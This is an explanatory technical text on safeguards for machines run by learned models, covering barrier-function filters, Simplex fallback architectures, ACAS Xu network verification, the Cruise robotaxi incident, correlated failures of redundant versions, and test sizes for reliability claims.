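A *safety filter* checks each command before the motors receive it and changes only the unsafe ones. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which measures the safety margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter chooses the command u closest to the model's command that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast:

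minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

In words, the safety margin must not shrink faster than α times its current size, so the machine has to use it up more slowly as it gets smaller.

For the factory vehicle, let the margin h be the distance to the person, d, minus the distance needed to stop. At full speed, h = d − 3.2 m. Let α be 1 per second. When the person is 7.2 m away, the margin is 4 m and may shrink at up to 4 m/s. The vehicle closes the distance at only 2 m/s, so the filter does not change the command. At 5.2 m the margin is 2 m, and full speed is just allowed. At shorter distances, the filter slows the vehicle, gently at first. A simple switch would do nothing until 3.2 m and then brake fully.

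The condition implies that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

so a margin that starts above zero never reaches it. The proof requires that the machine can always carry out the correction, which is why the braking distance has to be part of h. A larger α lets the vehicle keep its speed for longer, but it then has to brake harder.

### Filters for robots driven by large models

Developers can add a filter to a vision-language-action model without retraining the model, as *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does for a robot arm. A separate vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way. Another network finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. The software encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another, and the filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart using α = 10 per second. The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond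 per step.

In 1,600 simulated runs, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17 to 69 per cent. It also raised the share of tasks the robot completed from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles into the objects it needed. In the longest tasks, however, the success rate fell from 54 to 46 per cent.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids completely enclose both, but 31 per cent of the runs included a collision. The software sometimes picked the wrong object, or judged an object to be in the wrong place or smaller than it was. To remove stray measurements, it discards the fifth of the points furthest from the centre, which can cut off part of a real object. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit something.

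A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a similar filter on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the way. The robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it, but with the filter it often failed to finish the task. The filter had pushed the arm into positions missing from the training demonstrations, where the model no longer produced useful movements.

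Huang and colleagues then changed the demonstrations while keeping their number the same. In one set, people performed the task along varied paths without obstacles. In another, they steered around obstacles. The table gives the share of runs, out of 20, in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied paths | Filter, avoidance paths |
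|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Training on better demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided the obstacle in 80 per cent of runs, but in only 50 per cent when the obstacles were unfamiliar. When the model was trained on the avoidance demonstrations instead, the rates were 65 and 35 per cent.

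The perfect safety record comes from simple scenes, usually with one obstacle in view of a depth camera. That probably explains much of the difference from Hu and colleagues' results in cluttered simulations. Neither study tested the filter with people moving around the robot.

### Guarantees that rest on a wrong estimate

The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the filter uses the true margin. Suppose the factory vehicle's filter took its distances from the camera detector. If the detector missed a crouching worker, the filter would calculate a large margin, correct for an empty aisle, and let every command through.

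If engineers know the largest possible error in a distance, they can subtract it from the margin, as with the scanner's 0.3 m. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. Filters that use the best estimate and add a correction tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Other filters require a command that is safe in every state the machine could be in. These become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle, because swerving left may be safe from one possible position but not from another.

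Such methods need a limit on the error. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that one well-known type of filter assumes a fixed limit, but a learned model's error varies with the situation in ways nobody knows exactly. A missed person has no distance estimate, so no allowance for error can cover them. The factory's filter would therefore have to take its distances from the scanner.

Engineers can also correct a learned controller's observations instead of its commands. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares the two options for small drones that must keep apart when satellite positioning is poor. Both filters use the same worst-case estimate, but one changes the drone's action and the other changes the observation the controller receives.

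The reversed perception contracts of Miao and colleagues also correct the observation, by having the controller act on the riskiest state consistent with the model's output. Risk is measured by how close the car is to hitting the vehicle in front, leaving its lane or pointing across the road. The proof assumes that a command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes in time for a nearby vehicle also brakes in time for a more distant one. It is less convincing for steering, since a correction that brings a car back from the left edge of its lane could push a car near the right edge out of the lane.

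In the simulated drives, the results depended on the steering method. Across the same 15 combinations of road and bad weather, the correction made all of them safe with a simple geometric method, 12 with another and only 6 with a third. In the remaining failures, the estimated sets missed the true state. Even so, the differences suggest that developers should repeat the tests whenever they change the controller, although the correction deals only with perception.

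### Switching to a simpler controller

Instead of correcting the model's commands, a safeguard can take control away from it. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running. It has three parts:

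- a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe;
- a simple controller that can keep the machine out of danger;
- a monitor that decides which of them is in control.

In the factory vehicle, the first part is the detector and planning software, the second is the brakes with a fixed command to stop, and the third is the scanner with its 3.5 m rule.

The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned part may be far more capable, but it keeps control only while the safe controller could still bring the machine to safety. So the factory's engineers have to verify that the machine can stop safely, which is much easier than verifying that it can make deliveries.

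The monitor should therefore check whether the fallback would still work if the switch came one cycle later. For a vehicle driving straight at a stationary person, it can use the 3.2 m rule. Machines with more complicated movements have no such formula, so the monitor may have to calculate during operation which states they could reach.

Engineers usually prove in advance that the simple backup controller is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative in which the software calculates a backup path while the machine is operating and can always return to the last one it found to be safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checking safety during operation can replace the advance proof. In one case study, neural networks controlling a group of simulated F-16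 aircraft occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. This approach allows a more capable backup controller, but it requires more computation during operation and depends more on the model used to predict the aircraft's movements.

In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to return control to a neural controller and to retrain it after an unsafe command, and tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

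Suppose the factory made the scanner's field shrink as the vehicle slowed, because a slower vehicle needs less room to stop. Once the vehicle had stopped, the crouching worker would be outside the field. The detector would still miss them, so the vehicle would repeatedly start and stop, creeping towards the worker. The rule for restarting therefore has to be stricter than the rule for stopping. The vehicle could stay still until the full 3.5 m is clear, or until the supervisor has checked the aisle.

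### Collision avoidance in aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how hard it can be to verify a learned controller even when engineers know the intended answer for every input on a grid. Its designers calculated tables that give the best advice for each encounter, which is either to carry on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. These tables take up several gigabytes, more than typical onboard computers can easily hold, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce them in about a thousandth of the space.

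The networks are least accurate when the tables advise a turn, which is when accuracy matters most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the advice was to carry on, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was to turn. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong left turn instead of a weak one.

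Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop to find out whether the aircraft would collide. They started from every state in which two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, which counts as a near collision. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, to find the earlier states from which the networks' advice would lead there. If they could trace a near collision back to a distance beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, they had found an encounter in which the system could give advice from the moment the aircraft came into range and still failed. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, and then replayed each failure with the original networks.

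The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice instantly and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Even so, it usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the networks commanded a turn back into that path.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs was safe. Using the original networks, they found a near collision at 964 feet per second.

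Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters found 17 near collisions on average. When their heights were converging, finding one took about 14 such batches. These rates do not measure how often near collisions would happen in service, because the simulations sampled all speeds and angles evenly and the networks came from an early prototype.

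One proposed safeguard is a *safety net*, a small table of corrections for the network's known mistakes. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. Before the system enters service, engineers compare the network with the original table and store the correct advice wherever the two may disagree. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

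Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built complete safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of the system. For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks were right at 99.65 per cent of the grid points on average, and the networks and table of mistakes together took 4.76 MiB. For vertical manoeuvres, the networks were right at 97.77 per cent, and the combined size was 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it the table. A less accurate network would need a bigger table, but the advice at the grid points would be just as correct.

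This guarantee applies only at the grid points. Between them, the software uses the nearest point, whereas the original table-based versions interpolate. The real systems also have up to 10,000 times as many states. Most importantly, the guarantee covers agreement with the table, not collision avoidance, so a safety net would reproduce any dangerous advice in the table. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that earlier work had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, and it found further unsafe cases in networks for vertical manoeuvres.

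Boniol and colleagues question whether the networks are needed. They compress the tables into *binary decision diagrams*, chains of yes-or-no questions that share common parts. The compressed version gives the same advice as the original at every grid point. This seems the better choice when the full table exists and the compressed version fits on the aircraft. Neither method would help the factory's detector, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct answer.

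### When the fallback causes harm

Stopping is usually the best fallback for a slow vehicle on a factory floor. On a public road, a stopped car blocks traffic and other cars may hit it, so designers often add a second manoeuvre that moves it to the side. In October 2023, a car performing this manoeuvre seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco.

A driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction beside a car with a human driver. The other car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned:

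| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead, and immediate braking would avoid her |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands steering and braking |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
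| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the taxi's movement |
| 5.8 s | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The taxi first stopped because its software detected something in the road ahead. The software had lost track of the pedestrian by then, but it did not need to recognise her to brake, although it braked late. Pulling over safely required much more information, including where she was. The software had her location wrong and mistook the collision for a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering investigation also found an error in the taxi's estimate of its own position. Together, these mistakes led the taxi to move off instead of staying where it was.

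The fallback therefore relied on the same perception that had just failed. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. The wheel slip ended the manoeuvre, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Engineers call the intended end of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman objects that the name is too strong, because the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He recommends that a vehicle stay still after a collision until the system knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. He also suggests waiting briefly for remote staff. In this case they connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving.

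A vehicle that stays stopped can block traffic. San Francisco had strongly criticised Cruise because its taxis did this, and Koopman thinks the criticism may have influenced the design. But a traffic jam is much less harmful than dragging someone along the road, so after a collision the vehicle should stay still unless it has strong evidence that moving is safe.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise said one reason was the state's claim that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the accident. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles.

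The factory vehicle needs a similar rule. After any contact it should stay where it is, because it cannot detect whether someone is trapped underneath. Staying still would harm a person it had pinned against a wall, so people nearby also need a way to release the brakes and push it back by hand.

### Machines that cannot stop

An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely as the factory vehicle can. Its safe controller has to keep it flying and must take over early enough to complete the recovery. Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre as its safe controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes it as a roll followed by a pull. The manoeuvre is simple enough to analyse in advance, but if the system starts it too late, the aircraft will hit the ground even if the pull is perfect.

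Sometimes the system needs to act earlier than its range allows. In one encounter that Bak and Tran studied, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the slow aircraft still nearly collided with it. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can begin sooner, or adding an instruction not to turn.

An artificial pancreas can protect someone whose blood sugar is falling by pausing insulin, but a long pause can itself be dangerous. Its fallback might therefore pause the pump at first, then return to a conservative background dose and call for help. Even that dose would be wrong if blood sugar were still falling, so the device needs a working glucose sensor or a person who can measure blood sugar by hand.

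## Working out how much protection may be claimed

Even with the laser scanner as a safeguard, the factory vehicle will sometimes fail to stop for a person, because the detector misses them and the scanner does not make up for it. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by multiplying three numbers:

dangerous events per hour = demands per hour × P(model misses) × P(safeguard fails | model misses)

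A *demand* is an occasion when the vehicle has to stop for someone. The vertical bar means "given that", so the last number applies only to people the model has missed. It is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, because those people are not typical.

### Two estimates for one vehicle

Suppose the vehicle needs to stop for someone 10 times an hour, and the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 for the whole approach. (A brief miss does not count, because later frames make up for it.) The vehicle then depends on the scanner once every 100 hours. If the scanner fails once in a million demands, whoever the person is, the rate of dangerous events is

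10 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

or one in more than 11,000 years of continuous driving.

However, the scanner's laser sweeps a flat plane, say 30 cm above the floor. Someone lying down to reach under a rack is below that plane. The detector may well miss them too, if its training images show few people lying down. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people the detector misses are also outside the scanner's plane. The rate is then

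10 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ per hour

which is 10,000 times higher. A fleet of ten vehicles running day and night would have a dangerous event about every six weeks.

The figure of one in a million covers faults in the scanner's electronics, but the scanner works as designed in nearly all of these events. More reliable electronics would therefore make almost no difference. A second scanner close to the floor would help much more.

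The formula also leaves out the parts that both protections share, such as the brakes. If the brakes fail once in 10 million stops, they add 10 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour. That is a hundred times the first estimate, so the first estimate was too low even if the scanner and detector fail independently.

### Common-cause failure

In a *common-cause failure*, one condition defeats two or more protections at once. A person lying on the floor is one such condition for the factory vehicle. Others arise inside the software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that programs that combine data from several sensors often assume that the sensors degrade independently. That assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances, but a frozen frame or a delay can corrupt the data before the program combines it.

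For hardware, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses a *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a component's dangerous failures that also disable its duplicates. Suppose two identical valves can each shut off a pipe. Ignoring repair times and faults that self-tests detect, the chance that neither valve closes when needed is approximately

P ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between tests. The first term covers two separate failures and the second covers a shared one.

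The 61508 Association works through an example with 2.1 such failures per million hours, yearly tests and a β of 10 per cent. By the formula above, a single valve would fail to close about once in 110 demands. A pair would fail about once in 1,000, compared with about once in 9,000 if the valves failed independently. The second valve therefore reduces failures about ninefold instead of eightyfold, and shared causes account for nine-tenths of the pair's failures. The Association adds that engineers typically use the most conservative values of β without evaluating them properly.

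The protection that may be claimed also depends on how many hidden faults the yearly tests find. The complete shutdown system in the example reduces risk by a factor of 717 if the tests find all of them. The factor falls to 295 if they miss 15 per cent of the hidden faults in the valves and smaller shares in other parts of the system.

The 1 per cent for the factory vehicle has much the same role as β. But the detector and the scanner are not duplicates, so the engineers could learn little about people lying on the floor from a figure for duplicated hardware.

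### Why separately built versions fail together

The factory could instead add a second detector, built by a different team, but two teams working apart may still make related mistakes. Software engineers assumed that mistakes would be unrelated when they used *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a test of the idea. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together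 on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes, so the shared faults did not come from one group of classmates.

The result applies to one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it.

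Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect such results. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two separately developed versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

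The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

For example, suppose 1 person in 100 is hard to detect. Each detector has a 10 per cent chance of missing such a person and never misses anyone else, so it misses 1 person in 1,000 overall. Two detectors both miss the same person with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000. If their misses were independent across all people, the probability would be 1 in a million.

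The prospects are better if the two versions find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions A and B developed by different methods. The equation becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for one version tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than under independence. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it can detect people in dim aisles where a camera performs poorly. People lying on the floor are hard for both sensors to detect, which raises the covariance.

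Testing can reduce this kind of diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. If the factory puts both detectors through the same test course and fixes every mistake it finds, most of the remaining mistakes will involve situations the course leaves out, and both detectors may make them.

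### Measurements on learned models

Neural networks that do the same job also tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, 2021) trained networks to classify small images, such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks had different training data, structures and starting values, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60.

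For two detectors that each miss a fraction p of people, a correlation r means that both miss the same person with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and r is 0.6, both detectors would miss about 6 in 10,000 people. The second detector would find only four in ten of the people the first one misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the average correlation to zero by training the networks to make different mistakes, but this made each network less accurate. Showing the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to match independent networks. The researchers describe the experiments as preliminary, and the tasks were much simpler than finding people in a factory, so the figure of 0.60 is a reason for caution rather than a value to use in a calculation.

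A voting rule cannot correct a mistake that every detector makes. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses this fact to set limits on what voting can achieve. Suppose two detectors view a scene containing a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The combined system gets between one-third and two-thirds of the objects right, depending on the voting rule. Engineers can calculate these limits before choosing a rule, and if the upper limit is too low, they need a different detector.

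Voting can still reduce failures when programs share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. In a million tests of 48 programs, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected under independence. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. When they combined the programs in every possible group of three, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group would have been less than one, so a claim based on independence would have been hundreds of times too optimistic.

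Another test of AI-written code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found that programs from different models frequently failed on the same inputs, especially on edge cases. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five programs in that study achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Shared failures on edge cases are a bad sign for safeguards, which matter most in unusual situations.

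*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 language models and found that models that produce their outputs in similar ways tend to give the same wrong answers. Groups chosen for their differences agreed on a wrong answer less often. None of these studies of code and language models measured perception in a moving machine, so they support the general pattern but no particular number for the factory.

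### How much testing a claim needs

If the factory wants to claim that the scanner fails for no more than 1 per cent of the people the detector misses, it has to test the scanner on such people. Suppose the scanner's true failure rate is p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p, with 95 per cent confidence, of approximately

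p ≈ 3/n

To show that p is at most 1 per cent, the engineers therefore need about 300 camera misses without a scanner failure. The camera misses someone once every 100 hours, so collecting 300 misses takes 30,000 hours of operation. Ten vehicles running day and night would need about four months. If the scanner fails once during the test, the engineers need about 475 misses.

Testing cannot practically support the figure of one in a million. It would require 3 million cases in which the detector misses a person, and collecting them would take 300 million hours.

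The engineers could save time by finding postures that defeat the detector, putting a dummy in each and driving the vehicle towards it. But the 1 per cent would then apply to these staged misses, which may not resemble the misses that occur in normal work. Repeating one posture 300 times would also count as little more than one trial.

Ordinary operating records can be misleading. The vehicle can log a disagreement when the scanner stops it for someone the detector missed, but if both miss the person, it logs nothing unless there is a collision. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies disagreements between camera and laser detectors object by object, which can show where one of them is weak. To estimate how often the scanner and detector both miss someone, the factory would also need a separate record of where people were, perhaps from ceiling cameras.

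The same calculation applies to older safety systems. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. The protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was tested this way. Its target was 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but the British regulator accepted 1 in 1,000.

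Littlewood and colleagues also recommend a conservative rule for software that has changed: treat it as a new program and count only the tests since the change. The rule is severe for learned models because developers retrain them often. If the factory retrains its detector, the detector will miss different people, and the share of those people who are outside the scanner's plane may change. The 300 trials therefore have to start again, even though the scanner is the same.

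The share can also change without retraining. If maintenance work puts more people on the floor and the share rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the rate of dangerous events rises to 10⁻³ per hour. The National Academies committee has called for test datasets in which a model must keep the risk acceptable across a range of such frequencies.

Assuming independence is appealing because it would make testing far easier. Suppose a company wants to show that two detectors miss the same person no more than once in 100 million demands. Testing them together would take about 300 million demands. If their failures were independent, the company would only need to show that each detector misses no more than 1 person in 10,000, which takes about 37,000 demands per detector by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. But it would first have to establish independence, which requires evidence about joint failures.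 Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption at very low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

For cars, direct testing is impractical. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what it would take to show that a car's perception system causes far fewer deaths than human drivers do. Even under their most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Mathematical proof cannot yet replace testing. The National Academies committee wrote in 2025 that methods for verifying neural networks were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use.

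### Claiming credit for a second model

Engineers disagree about how much a second model or a monitor should count for in a safety claim. The strict view is that it should count for nothing until someone has measured its benefit. Knight and Leveson wanted to defer N-version programming in crucial systems until there was more evidence. In 1992, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe issued similarly strict guidelines for civil aviation. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a company could offer diverse software as an alternative to some standard checks, but had to demonstrate its specific benefit.

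Manufacturers drew different conclusions. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340 for additional confidence, but certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps prevent mistakes in the requirements, which every version would share.

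On the more generous view, a second version usually helps, so giving it no credit is unrealistic. Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence that diversity makes a system more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much. They also knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse software, but considered this weak evidence because single versions might have done equally well. Ron and colleagues' voting results support the generous view more directly.

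The two views are easier to reconcile than they appear, because a safeguard can be worth building even if nobody can put a number on it. When a company does need a number, it should find out whether each protection works in the cases that defeat the other. The factory's rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour could arise in two very different ways:

| Dangerous events per hour | 1% of all people are outside the scanner's plane | Only people the detector misses are ever outside it |
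|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scanner alone | 0.1 | 0.00011 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In the middle column, the detector finds nearly everyone the scanner cannot, so adding it makes dangerous events a thousand times rarer. In the last column, it misses everyone outside the scanner's plane and reduces dangerous events by only about 9 per cent, so giving it full credit, which would be right in the first case, would greatly overstate the protection. The factory could find out which case applies in an afternoon by having a dozen people lie on the floor in front of a stationary vehicle.

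The same reasoning applies to a runtime monitor, which deserves credit only for the dangerous misses it catches in time.

### What the standards ask for

Established safety standards give little help with learned models. They do not cover AI, and some forbid it, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024). This technical report from two international standards bodies offers guidance rather than requirements.

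A three-part ISO/IEC series, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to follow it. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will contain examples. The series was still in preparation on 11 April 2026, when the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed. ISO (2024) has published a separate specification for road vehicles, PAS 8800, which includes conformity requirements and a section on applying ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, to AI systems.

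TR 5469 starts from the job that the AI does. ISO/IEC (2024) define several *usage levels*, shown here with examples from the factory:

| Level | Role of the AI | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | The factory counts the detector as part of the emergency stop |
| A2 | Helps such a system without making its decisions | A network warns that the scanner's window is dirty |
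| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A network generates test images |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The detector's misses determine how often the vehicle needs the scanner |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A network on a separate computer schedules deliveries |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

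This gives the factory a good reason to base its claim on the scanner, which engineers can assess by established methods. The detector would then be at level C instead of A1. The factory would still have to support its figure for how often the detector misses people, because if the detector missed ten times as many, the scanner would have to act ten times as often.

If a company does rely on redundant models, ISO/IEC recommend making them as different as possible, for example by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. If the monitor is an AI system, its developers should consider how independent it is of the model it checks. ISO/IEC accept a statistical limit on error rates instead of an absolute one, provided the test data is similar enough to what the system will meet in use. They also suggest including rare but severe events in the tests more often than they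 occur in reality.

This guidance is weakest on common-cause failures. The report allows a company to argue that redundant networks have none, and to demonstrate this through simulation. But a simulation can reveal a shared failure only in the situations it includes, and Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests that networks doing the same job will nearly always share some. A measured upper limit on joint failures, such as the factory's 1 per cent, is a more modest claim and much easier to defend.

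## Finding errors that masking has hidden

Whatever keeps a model's error from doing damage also removes the most obvious sign of the error. Suppose the factory's detector misses a crouching worker, the laser scanner stops the vehicle, and the worker walks away. The delivery is a few seconds late. Unless someone records why the vehicle stopped, nobody will correct the detector, and it will probably miss the next crouching worker too.

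Pereira and Thomas (2020), in *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, list hazards that arise at each stage of a model's development. One is a wrong prediction that does not affect the system's behaviour, so that the model fails "silently". They mention it only briefly, but say it can compromise the choice of safety-critical scenarios. Developers often choose what to test from the failures they have seen. If a model's errors on crouching workers never cause a visible failure, developers may never test the model on crouching workers.

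A *latent fault* is present but has shown no effect, and nobody has noticed it. The scanner could keep the gap in the detector's training images latent for years, when otherwise the gap would be exposed the first time the vehicle hit someone.

### Feedback that hides a growing fault

Suppose a worn wheel makes the factory vehicle drift sideways. If the steering controller adds up past deviations as well as reacting to the current one, it can completely cancel a steady drift of up to 3 cm per frame. The vehicle stays on its line whether the drift is 1 cm per frame, which uses a third of the steering range, or 2.9 cm, which uses nearly all of it. At 3.2 cm, the steering falls short by 2 mm per frame, and the vehicle reaches a rack 8 cm away in 40 frames, or four seconds.

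A record of the vehicle's position would show nothing wrong until those last four seconds, whereas a record of its steering commands could show the fault growing for weeks. The same would be true if the drift came from a learned controller whose commands were becoming more biased.

An autopilot hid a developing problem in this way on 19 February 1985. China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to respond to the throttle and then lost power. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot, which had no learned model, resisted by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, the main control for correcting uneven thrust.

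| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
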